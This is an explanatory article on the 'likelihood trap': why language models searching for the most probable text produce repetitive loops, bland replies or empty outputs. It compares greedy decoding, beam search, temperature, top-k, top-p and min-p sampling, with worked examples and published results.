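# The likelihood trap: why language models repeat themselves when decoding seeks the most probable text

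## How a language model's predictions become text

Language models, the systems that produce the text in chatbots, can assign a probability to any piece of text. Readers tend to rate text more highly as its probability rises, but beyond a certain point their ratings fall. The most probable texts often consist of one phrase repeated over and over. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) named this finding the likelihood trap in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*.

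Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, printed a typical case. They gave GPT-2 Large, a model from OpenAI, the opening of a spoof news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and ran a search for a highly probable continuation. The output starts as a plausible report of a study, credits it to researchers at a Mexican university, and then does this:

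> Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/Universidad…

The name appears seven times before the printed excerpt breaks off. The search found this text because the model gives text of this kind a very high probability, not because of a bug. The model supplies the probabilities, and a separate procedure, called a decoding rule, uses them to pick the words.

### Probabilities for tokens and for whole texts

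A language model works on tokens, each a word or a part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define the model by what it computes: given the text so far, a probability for everything that could come next. The list of candidates, the vocabulary, has tens of thousands of entries, and one of them is a special marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole text, its likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

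P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This left-to-right factorization is exact, because any probability distribution over texts can be factored this way. If there is a prompt, every factor is also conditioned on it. The factorization also makes such a distribution possible to write down. Aboulalaâ (2026) calculates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens, far too many to list a probability for each. But a model can compute the probability of any one of them from a hundred next-token distributions.

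In an invented example, the text so far is "The ferry was late because of the", and only five tokens can come next: "fog" with probability 0.50, "wind" with 0.25, "tide" with 0.16, "strike" with 0.07 and "otter" with 0.02.

Products of many numbers below one shrink fast, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative log-probability of a token measures its surprise. With natural logarithms, "fog" scores 0.69 and "otter" 3.91. Entropy is the average surprise, with each token weighted by its own probability:

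H = −Σ p ln p = 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.293 + 0.186 + 0.078 ≈ 1.25

A distribution that puts all its probability on one token has an entropy of zero. The maximum for five tokens is ln 5, about 1.61, reached when all five are equally likely.

Entropy describes a distribution before anyone has picked a token. Perplexity scores a particular text, whether a person or a model wrote it. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

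perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

Suppose the ferry sentence continues with "fog", and the model then gives "that" a probability of 0.40. The two tokens have a likelihood of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 and a perplexity of 2.24. Aboulalaâ interprets perplexity as a branching factor. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If every token of a text had a probability of 0.99, its perplexity would be 1.01. Perplexity averages over tokens, which matters because each added token lowers the likelihood and so puts long texts at a disadvantage whatever they contain. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities from two models are hard to compare unless both models divide text into tokens in the same way.

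### Training on real text, generating from its own

Training fits these distributions to documents that people wrote. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The input at the following position contains the actual token, whatever the model predicted, which is called teacher forcing. This is fast because the whole document is available in advance, so a transformer (the standard architecture) can process all its positions in one pass.

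In a later draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a guessing game that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. One player hides a passage and the other guesses it word by word. After each guess, the guesser learns the correct word and continues from the correct text. A bad guess is penalized once and has no further effect.

During generation, the decoding rule picks a token, the token is added to the input, and the model computes the next distribution from the longer input. These steps repeat until the rule picks the end marker or the text reaches a length limit. In Jurafsky and Martin's running example, after "So long and thanks for", the token "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.33. Adding "all" to the text raises the probability of "the" as the next token to 0.77.

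An odd choice therefore stays in the input. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls teacher forcing a "comfort zone" because the real token replaces even a badly wrong prediction during training, which does not happen during generation. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Controllable AI* (2026) describes how small early errors can compound once the model's output no longer resembles its training text. The two procedures do differ in this way, but the difference does not by itself explain why the output repeats instead of moving on to something new.

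### Searching for the most probable text

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which is "fog" in the ferry sentence, so the same prompt always leads to the same text.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable text, which statisticians call the mode. Suppose the model gives "fog" a probability of 0.50 and "wind" 0.25 as the first token. The most probable token after "fog" is "that", at 0.40, while after "wind" it is a full stop, at 0.90. Greedy decoding writes "fog that", with a likelihood of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. "Wind" followed by a full stop has a higher likelihood, 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225, but greedy decoding misses it because it chooses "fog" at the first step.

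Beam search keeps b partial texts at once, where b is the beam width. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible token, scores the results by their likelihood, and keeps the best b. A width of one is greedy decoding. A width of two is enough in the ferry example, because the search keeps both "fog" and "wind" at the first step, and "wind" with its full stop scores highest at the second. Many implementations also divide the log-likelihood by some power of the text's length, to offset the advantage of short texts. The unicorn passage came from beam search with a width of 32.

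Beam search can still miss the mode if the mode begins with tokens that fall outside the beam. Exact search avoids this by discarding a partial text only when it already scores lower than a complete text the search has found. This is safe because adding tokens never raises a text's likelihood. Among two-token continuations of the ferry sentence, once the search has found the one with "wind", at 0.225, it can rule out everything that starts with "tide", "strike" or "otter" without checking what follows. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes exact searches that Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne ran on machine translation models, where the source sentence narrows the options. Finding the exact mode is generally not feasible for long open-ended text, so beam search is used instead.

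### Drawing tokens at random

Pure sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. If the model gives "fog" a probability of 0.5 and "otter" 0.02, sampling picks "fog" half the time and "otter" one time in fifty. Aboulalaâ compares this to a dart landing at random on a line of length one, where each token covers a segment as long as its probability.

Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities at that step. This is exactly equivalent to drawing a whole text from the model's distribution over texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Greedy decoding has no similar guarantee, since taking the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable text. But pure sampling sometimes picks from the tail, the thousands of tokens with a tiny probability each. Aboulalaâ calculates that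 if implausible tokens hold 3 per cent of the probability at every step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one. The model then predicts every later token from a text that includes it.

Most systems therefore reshape the distribution before they draw. Temperature, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. (Software does this by dividing the network's raw scores by T, which comes to the same thing.) At T = 0.5, "fog" climbs from 0.50 to 0.73 and the entropy falls from 1.25 to 0.80. At T = 2, "fog" drops to 0.35 and the entropy rises to 1.49. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, show what the setting trades off. Of all the distributions one could draw from, temperature sampling uses the one that maximizes

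(average log-probability of the token) + T × (entropy of the distribution)

At T = 1, the optimal distribution is the model's own, so decoding is pure sampling. As T approaches zero, the entropy term disappears and decoding becomes greedy.

Temperature acts on one token at a time, which differs from applying it to whole texts. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example in which two possible first tokens, A and B, each have a probability of 0.5. A leads to two complete texts with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and B leads to two with probabilities of 0.25 each. A and B stay equally likely at any per-token temperature. But applying a temperature of 0.5 to the four complete texts raises A's probability to 0.58, because A leads to the most probable text.

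Truncation sampling deletes improbable tokens outright and rescales the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability, usually 0.05 to 0.1. On the ferry distribution the one-step rules give these chances of being the next token:

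| Token | Pure sampling | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fog | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| wind | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| tide | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| strike | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| otter | 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p stops at "tide", where the running total reaches 0.91. Min-p sets its threshold at 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, so "strike" stays in.

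Top-k's weakness is that k stays fixed while the distributions vary. After "The capital of France is", a k of 40 lets in 39 poor candidates, and at the start of a story the same k may exclude good ones. Top-p and min-p both adjust to the distribution, and their results differ mainly at high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues use a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent, which falls to 34.4 per cent at a temperature of 3. At that temperature, top-p still admits "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

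The order of the steps also matters. If the T = 2 adjustment comes first, top-p keeps four tokens in the ferry example to reach 0.9, and "strike" is a candidate again. According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems in 2026 normally sample with a temperature and top-p, and no longer use beam search.

### What belongs to the model and what to the rule

A model is a set of conditional distributions over the next word, one for every possible context, and a decoding rule specifies how to use them. The model outputs the entire distribution, and choosing a word from it is a separate decision problem with its own standard of success. Aboulalaâ therefore objects to the common description of a model as something that predicts the best next word.

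The decoding rule does not change the probabilities that the model assigns in a given context, but it does determine which contexts arise. Pure sampling produces each partial text as often as the model's probabilities imply. Beam search can produce a partial text that pure sampling would almost never reach, and the text that follows then depends on the model's predictions for that unusual context.

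A claim about looping can concern either the model alone or the model together with its decoding rule. If the claim is that a model gives the tenth copy of a phrase a probability of 0.99, anyone can test it without decoding by feeding in nine copies and reading the model's probabilities for the next one. Whether a system loops depends on both the model and the rule, so changing the rule can change whether it loops. For example, the model always gives the end marker some probability, however small, but a truncation rule may remove the marker, and then the text cannot stop at that point.

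The boundary between a language model and its decoding rule is partly a convention. Ji and colleagues treat a one-step rule as a function that turns the model's distribution into a new one. Greedy decoding, for example, puts all the probability on a single token. A model combined with a one-step rule is therefore just another set of conditional distributions. (Beam search does not fit this scheme because it compares partial texts as wholes.) An engineer could build a temperature of 0.5 into the network's last layer and call the result a different model at a temperature of 1. Some developers have in effect moved the boundary already. Aboulalaâ reports that several frontier models now accept only the default sampling settings, with the decoder tuned as part of the product. The distinction is still useful because teacher forcing trains only the model. Its loss depends on the probabilities the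 model assigns to real text, not on the rule that will later choose tokens.

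## What happens when likelihood is maximized

The likelihood trap is the fall in readers' ratings once a text's likelihood passes a certain point. Below that point, favoring probable tokens during decoding tends to improve the writing. In open-ended tasks, where the prompt allows many good continuations, text beyond that point usually degenerates into repetition, but the definition doesn't require this. A model whose most probable texts were all empty or all ungrammatical would also show the trap.

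An older complaint about probable text is that it is bland. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a chatbot on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles and used beam search with a beam width of 200 to list its most probable replies. For the question "what is your name?" the top reply was "I don't know.", with an average log-probability of −0.91 per token. "My name is Robert." ranked much lower, at −1.55. The phrase "I don't know" occurs in 0.45 per cent of the subtitle sentences and fits almost any question, while each specific answer is rare.

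Such a reply is fluent, and it stops where it should. Zhang and colleagues point out that people say it all the time, and that the trouble starts when a chatbot gives it on every turn. Blandness therefore shows up across many outputs, whereas a loop spoils a single one. Li and colleagues changed the score from log P(reply | message) to

log P(reply | message) − λ log P(reply)

The second term penalizes replies that are likely regardless of the message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a version of this score, the number of distinct word pairs per generated word rose from 0.107 to 0.175 on Twitter conversations.

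Pure sampling tends to produce incoherent text rather than loops. Given the unicorn prompt, GPT-2 Large wrote about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that say "Lunch, marge." Given a prompt about stranded whales, it described a migrating species named "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues attribute this incoherence to the tail of the distribution, whose tokens together get more probability than they should. *Mirostat* (2020) describes a "boredom trap" when k or p is small and the text repeats itself, and a "confusion trap" when they are large and the text grows less predictable the longer it runs.

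The term is now used more loosely. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to both repetitive loops and dull vocabulary, but its remedy treats these as separate problems. One part lowers the score of words that are common in any context, much as Li and colleagues did for whole replies, and another penalizes a token for each time it appeared in the last 128 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' narrower sense has the advantage that anyone can test it by collecting ratings and comparing them with likelihoods.

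### Loops in GPT-2

The best-known measurements come from Holtzman and colleagues, who generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large to compare decoding rules. Each prompt was the opening of a web document held out from training, at most 40 tokens long. Generation stopped at the model's end marker or at 200 tokens. The researchers then used GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of each set of passages and of the human-written text.

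The table lists some of their results, from the most predictable text to the least. The third column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token, which is the reciprocal of the perplexity.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Typical token probability | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.68 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.67 | 73.66% |
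| Top-k, k = 40, with T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.29 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.15 | 0.78% |
| Sampling with T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.10 | 0.66% |
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.08 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.04 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding ended in a loop in nearly three out of four passages. The difference in perplexity compounds over the length of a passage. A 200-token passage has a log-likelihood of about −81 at the greedy average and −503 at the human average, so the model assigns the greedy passage a probability roughly 10¹⁸³ times higher.

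Holtzman and colleagues point out that ordinary human writing has a far lower likelihood than the text beam search finds. This is their reply to the argument that good text with an even higher likelihood exists and the search failed to find it. Their reply doesn't rule out an excellent passage with a perplexity of 1.3, but it does mean that a better search would move away from the likelihoods typical of human writing.

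Sampling rules also start to loop when their settings bring them close to greedy decoding. Top-k with k = 40 looped in 0.78 per cent of passages, and adding a temperature of 0.7, a common combination at the time, raised this to 8.86 per cent. Pure sampling looped about as rarely as people do, but its perplexity was almost twice that of human text. Top-p at 0.95 came close to human text on both measures. So did top-k with k = 640, which had a perplexity of 13.82 and looped in 0.28 per cent of passages. This suggests that the amount of truncation mattered more than the choice between top-k and top-p, at least on these two measures.

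A passage counts as a loop only if it ends with a phrase of two or more tokens that occurs at least three times in a row. This rule misses loops that end before the passage does, and loops of phrases longer than about 66 tokens, which can't fit three times into 200 tokens. It can also miss near-copies. In the whale example, beam search kept restating that strandings had risen by more than 50 per cent in the past year, with slightly different wording each time.

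Shorter texts tend to have higher likelihood, which also helps to explain why beam search appears to loop less than half as often as greedy decoding in the table, even though their perplexities are almost the same. Holtzman and colleagues found that beam outputs get steadily shorter as the beam widens, and they attribute most of the fall in repetition to this. A wider beam more often keeps a continuation that ended early, which has no room for three copies of a phrase. The number of distinct three-token sequences stayed flat as the beam widened, far below the number in human text, so the wider beams did not produce more varied text. On the unicorn prompt, beams of 64 or more made both GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL stop before generating any text. Machine translation models behave similarly, often giving the empty translation the highest likelihood.

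None of these figures measures readers' opinions. Holtzman and colleagues had 20 people rate each of 200 passages per decoding rule, but not for greedy decoding or beam search. They combined the ratings with the model's probabilities into one score for how hard it is to tell machine text from human text. Top-p at 0.95 scored 0.97, pure sampling 0.67, and top-k with k = 40 scored 0.19. A low score can mean that readers disliked the text, or just that its probabilities distinguished it from human text, so the score can't show where quality starts to fall.

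### Where quality turns down

Zhang and colleagues measured quality and likelihood separately. They also used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and prompted it with the first 20 words of news articles. Every continuation had 30 tokens, so shorter texts could not score a higher likelihood because of their length. They chose 100 continuations across a wide range of likelihoods, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

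Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of five continuations with similar likelihoods. The averages generally rise with log-likelihood up to −58.09, then fall. Over 30 tokens, a log-likelihood of −58.09 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.9.

One of their prompts reports that the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, have won their first four games under a new coach. It breaks off after "Quarterback Matt Ryan has the". A continuation with a log-likelihood of −14 places the team "in the thick of the NFC South race" and then copies the prompt's first sentence word for word. Another, at −74, compares the team with the Falcons of 2010 and moves on to one of its defenders. The model gives the copy a probability about 10²⁶ times higher. Their second prompt is a complaint about a company's phone menu, and it shows the same pattern:

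| Continuation | Log-likelihood | Perplexity over 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falcons, copies the prompt | −14 | 1.6 |
| Phone menu, copies the prompt | −23 | 2.2 |
| *Turning point* | −58.09 | 6.9 |
| Falcons, reasonable | −74 | 11.8 |
| Phone menu, reasonable | −86 | 17.6 |
| Phone menu, garbled names and letters | −229 | about 2,070 |

The copies have perplexities close to those Holtzman and colleagues found for greedy decoding, and the reasonable Falcons continuation has a perplexity close to that of human text. But thirty tokens are too few for much more than one copy of the prompt, and neither copy would count as a loop under Holtzman and colleagues' rule. The crowdworkers judged only overall quality, and Zhang and colleagues added the labels "repetition" and "nonsense" themselves as illustrations. The ratings therefore show that quality falls, and the examples suggest possible reasons.

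The hundred continuations were grouped in fives, so the curve has only twenty points, too few to take the decimals in −58.09 seriously. Raters also disagreed a lot. When five of them judged the same pairs of continuations, their agreement as measured by Fleiss's kappa was 0.196, where zero means chance and one means perfect agreement. These raters had passed a qualifying test that eliminated most candidates. The appendix reports that 136 of 550 passed, though the main text gives the number of raters as 146. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the task, since people have no common standard for good prose. They also ran one batch of comparisons twice with different raters and got consistent results.

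A later experiment found the same downturn. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) had five people rate each of more than 3,000 stories and news summaries. The stories were written by people or generated by a medium-sized GPT-2 under several decoding rules, and their scores again rose with probability and then fell. The low-probability end of the curve is less certain. Most decoding rules avoid very improbable text, so fewer than 5 per cent of the texts were much less probable than the model's average sample.

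### Aiming just below the turning point

If quality rises with likelihood up to a known point, a sampler should do well by aiming just below it. Zhang and colleagues built one and called it selective sampling. It draws a complete continuation by pure sampling and discards it if its log-likelihood is above the cutoff, which they set at the turning point. Otherwise it keeps the continuation x with probability

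( P(x) / P(cutoff) )^(1/τ − 1)

where τ is a temperature for whole texts. At τ = 0.5 the exponent is 1. A continuation exactly at the cutoff always survives, and one that is ten log units less probable survives about once in 22,000 draws. The survivors follow the model's distribution over whole texts, sharpened by the temperature and cut off at the top.

The cutoff seemed to exclude almost nothing, since Zhang and colleagues counted under 0.5 per cent of sampled text beyond it. A model that samples from its own distribution therefore hardly ever produces text in the trap, but a decoding rule that searches for high likelihood favours such text.

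"Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation" compared selective sampling with temperature, top-k and top-p sampling. It tested five settings of each, using nearly 10,000 continuations and more than 38,000 paired ratings. Because a sampling rule can usually gain quality by giving up variety, the paper compared the rules at equal entropy. At high entropy, temperature, top-k and top-p did about equally well. At low entropy, top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Selective sampling was consistently the worst.

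Part of the reason may be that total likelihood doesn't show how the probability is spread over the tokens. A log-likelihood of −60 can come from thirty tokens at −2 each, or from twenty-five at −1.2 and five at −6, and a token at −6 has a probability of only 0.0025. Rules that work token by token tend to avoid text with such improbable tokens, while selective sampling treats both cases alike. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired continuations from different rules that had the same total likelihood. Raters clearly preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those from pure sampling, though the difference was less clear for the other rules. Even so, the result means that likelihood can't be the only thing that separates good continuations from bad ones.

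The other likely reason is that one cutoff doesn't suit every prompt. Almost no samples exceed it for some prompts, while for others it may remove nearly half of the samples and leave the worse ones. The 0.5 per cent figure can't hold for every prompt either, and Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with samples from only one. A text can be highly probable because the prompt makes a good continuation easy to predict. The turning point at −58.09 is an average over prompts, and for some of them the trap must begin at a higher likelihood, if it begins at all.

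### Larger models, tuned models and other tasks

Together, these experiments are solid evidence that when GPT-2 continues web text, searching for high likelihood produces loops or very short outputs, and that readers prefer continuations of moderate likelihood. But the findings may not apply to current chatbots. GPT-2 dates from 2019, is small by current standards and was trained only to predict text. Current chatbots are trained further, often on people's preferences, and much of their work is very different from continuing a news story.

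Size alone doesn't appear to remove the problem. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the single most probable output of models in Meta's LLaMA family is still often empty, especially for open-ended inputs. When an instruction-tuned version's most probable output is not empty, however, it is usually good. Loops also persist: *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports a looping rate of 26.6 per cent for one large language model under greedy decoding and 5.9 per cent under sampling, though its measure differs from Holtzman and colleagues'.

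Training on preferences changes the relation between probability and quality in a way that can be worked out on paper. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from a standard description of such training. The tuned model's probability for a text y is its probability under the original model, P(y), reweighted by a reward r(y) that stands for human approval:

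log P_tuned(y) = log P(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Here β controls how strongly the reward counts. In a large sample from the tuned model, the left-hand side averages close to the negative of that model's entropy. Because this average is almost fixed, a large sample with a higher average likelihood under the original model than another must have a lower average reward. Tan and colleagues also found this trade-off in open models. It differs from the likelihood trap because it has no turning point, and quality here means a reward model's score. Still, it gives little support to the idea that tuning makes the original model's likelihood a safer guide.

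In Holtzman and colleagues' figures, pure sampling from GPT-2 produced text that was more surprising to the model than human writing, with an average surprise per token of 3.12 against 2.52. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, found the reverse with 28 recent models, sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. Published short stories were two to four times as surprising to the models as the models' own continuations. The ratio was a little above 2 for models without further tuning, and instruction tuning usually increased it. The two results aren't directly comparable, because fiction is harder to predict than the average web page and Sui had to estimate the probability of any human token outside a model's top 20. But the reversal is large, and it suggests that recent models can write too predictably even without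 a decoding rule that favors likely text.

Sui also found that more surprising passages were slightly better, as judged by a separate model trained on experts' preferences. The correlations between surprise and quality averaged 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. In about a third of the combinations of model and dataset, quality rose with surprise and then fell, as the likelihood trap would suggest, but the curvature explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in quality.

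The clearest exception to the GPT-2 results comes from problems with a right answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised the probabilities of whole texts to the fourth power and sampled from the resulting distribution, with no cutoff at the top. Selective sampling had aimed at the same kind of distribution. Their method repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and compares the likelihoods of the two versions to decide which to keep. On competition mathematics, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent, compared with 69.0 per cent for ordinary low-temperature sampling. On programming problems, it raised the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 32.9 to 62.2 per cent.

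A likely solution to an equation is often correct, but a likely continuation of a news story may just repeat its first sentence. On everyday requests, judged by another language model, Qwen2.5-7B gained much less than in mathematics, with its win rate against a reference model rising from 7.05 to 8.59 per cent. Even in mathematics, accuracy was best at the fourth power and roughly level from the second power upward, so pushing further towards the most probable answer brought no extra benefit. Karan and Du caution that maximizing likelihood outright is not necessarily the best way to reason.

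## Why the most likely text is not typical text

Some of the likelihood trap would remain even in a perfect model, one that gave every text a probability equal to its frequency in the source of the training data. This is because the single most probable outcome can look very different from ordinary outcomes. Errors in a model's learned probabilities therefore don't fully explain why it ranks loops and empty texts highest, even though people rarely write them.

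### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and someone tosses it 100 times. Heads is more likely than tails on every toss, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any one sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰. The all-heads sequence is therefore (0.6/0.4)⁴⁰, or about 11 million, times as likely.

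Still, a machine that made a billion runs of 100 tosses every second would need nearly 500,000 years, on average, to get all heads once. About 8 per cent of runs have exactly 60 heads, because there are 1.4 × 10²⁸ different sequences that do.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use the same coin to introduce the typical set, a standard idea from information theory. The entropy of one toss is 0.673 nats (the unit of surprise when the logarithms are natural). A sequence with 60 heads has exactly this average surprise per toss, while 100 heads has only 0.511. The typical set contains every sequence x of length n whose average surprise is close to the entropy H:

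| −(1/n) ln P(x) − H | < ε

For 100 tosses and ε = 0.05, these are the sequences with 48 to 72 heads, which make up about 99 per cent of runs. The mode, all heads, is well outside this set. However small ε is, the set's share of the probability approaches 1 as the sequences get longer, and the set then contains roughly e^(nH) sequences, each with probability roughly e^(−nH). The mode is atypical even though the probabilities are exactly right.

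Tokens differ from coin tosses because each token's distribution depends on the text before it. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version of the result that allows for this. In a long text drawn by pure sampling, the average surprise is very likely to be close to the average entropy of the model's distributions at each step. Those entropies depend on the text itself, so a loop in which every token is nearly certain also meets this condition, with surprise and entropy both near zero. Such a loop is atypical only when its entropy is compared with that of other texts.

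### A mode with almost no probability

If pure sampling almost never produces the mode, the mode's flaws may be weak evidence about the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued this for machine translation in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding means searching for the mode. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 translations of each sentence by pure sampling. On the standard test sets, the distinct translations among those 1,000 covered on average 7 to 9 per cent of the probability for German, and less than 1 per cent for the other two languages. For German, the samples included beam search's output for fewer than half of the sentences. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is "essentially arbitrary".

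The samples as a group looked more like real translations. On held-out text, their lengths, word frequencies and word order were fairly close to those of human translations, while beam search usually produced translations that were too short. Eikema and Aziz therefore recommend a rule that uses the whole distribution, minimum Bayes risk decoding. It draws S samples y₁ to y_S and picks the candidate h that resembles them most on average:

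maximize over h: (1/S) × [u(y₁, h) + … + u(y_S, h)]

Here u measures how similar two translations are. With 30 samples and the automatic quality score METEOR as u, the rule averaged 28.8 points on the test sets, against 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. It beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala and lost to it for German. Searching for the mode is the same rule with u set to 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. That is an odd standard for translation, because many different answers can be good.

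This argument shows that a bad mode doesn't prove the distribution is bad, but it doesn't explain why the mode is bad. Every long text has a tiny probability, including the samples that Eikema and Aziz found to be reasonably good. If the mode were arbitrary in the ordinary sense, it would usually be about as good as a sample. It is often much worse, and it tends to go wrong in the same few ways.

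### Empty translations

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Under a standard transformer, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker, for 51.8 per cent of the sentences. Under a larger transformer, this still happened for 25.8 per cent. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one, while beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of the sentences, and its higher score depended on those failures.

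An empty output can be the most probable one because it needs only one improbable token. Suppose the model gives the end marker a probability of 1 in 5,000 at the first step. A 40-token translation is less probable than that if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is below about 0.81, and a mean that high is hard to reach when a sentence has many good translations. Longer translations need an even higher mean. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the most probable output was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

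Stahlberg and Byrne also tried ruling out short outputs. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were only 30 to 50 per cent as long. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search's 37.0 on the same sentences. So the most probable translation of the right length was fine, but the model gave shorter ones higher probabilities. They regard this as a serious error in the model, which fails to account for whether a translation covers the content of its source. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), a later paper that used exact search to list the ten most probable translations, supports them with an example in which the model ranked the empty output first and the best translation tenth.

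Widening the beam can still make recent models less accurate. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, dropped sharply once the beam was wider than two, while a third, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gained nothing from wider beams. The problem is therefore not limited to the translation models of 2019, though these results don't establish its cause.

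### Junk in the training data

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, reject the step from a bad mode to a bad model. Training data contain some junk, and a model that fits the data perfectly must give the junk its true frequency. If the junk has little variety, that is enough to make it the mode. Suppose there are N equally likely good texts and M equally likely bad ones, and a share ε of the data is bad. Each bad text has a probability of ε/M and each good one (1 − ε)/N, so the bad ones are more probable once

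ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

If a short sentence has 20 equally common good translations and the data also contains 10 equally common bad outputs, a bad output becomes the most likely one only when bad outputs make up more than a third of the data. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally common good abstracts, and then a share of about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ for the 10 bad outputs is enough.

The same thing happens with ordinary web text. Suppose one document in a million is the same error page, word for word. A perfect model gives that page a probability of 10⁻⁶. An ordinary text of 200 tokens, at 2.5 nats per token, has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. Even a six-token text at that rate is less probable than the error page. The most probable good text may be far more probable than an ordinary one, but only a very short text has a realistic chance of matching the error page. A good text of 200 tokens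 would need a typical token probability of 0.93, compared with the 0.08 that GPT-2 gave to human writing.

Pure sampling would produce the error page once in a million tries, so this kind of junk hardly affects it. Junk with a lot of variety has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story contains ten mistakes on average, and only about 3 in 100,000 contain none. The mode contains no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is always the most likely one.

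They then looked for exact modes in several models. The table combines their results with those of Stahlberg and Byrne. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained further on instructions or conversations.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | English to German | 51.8% |
| Larger transformer | English to German | 25.8% |
| MarianMT | Chinese to English | 57.7% |
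| GPT-2, 345 million parameters, tuned on short stories | Last sentence of a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Instructions | 16% |
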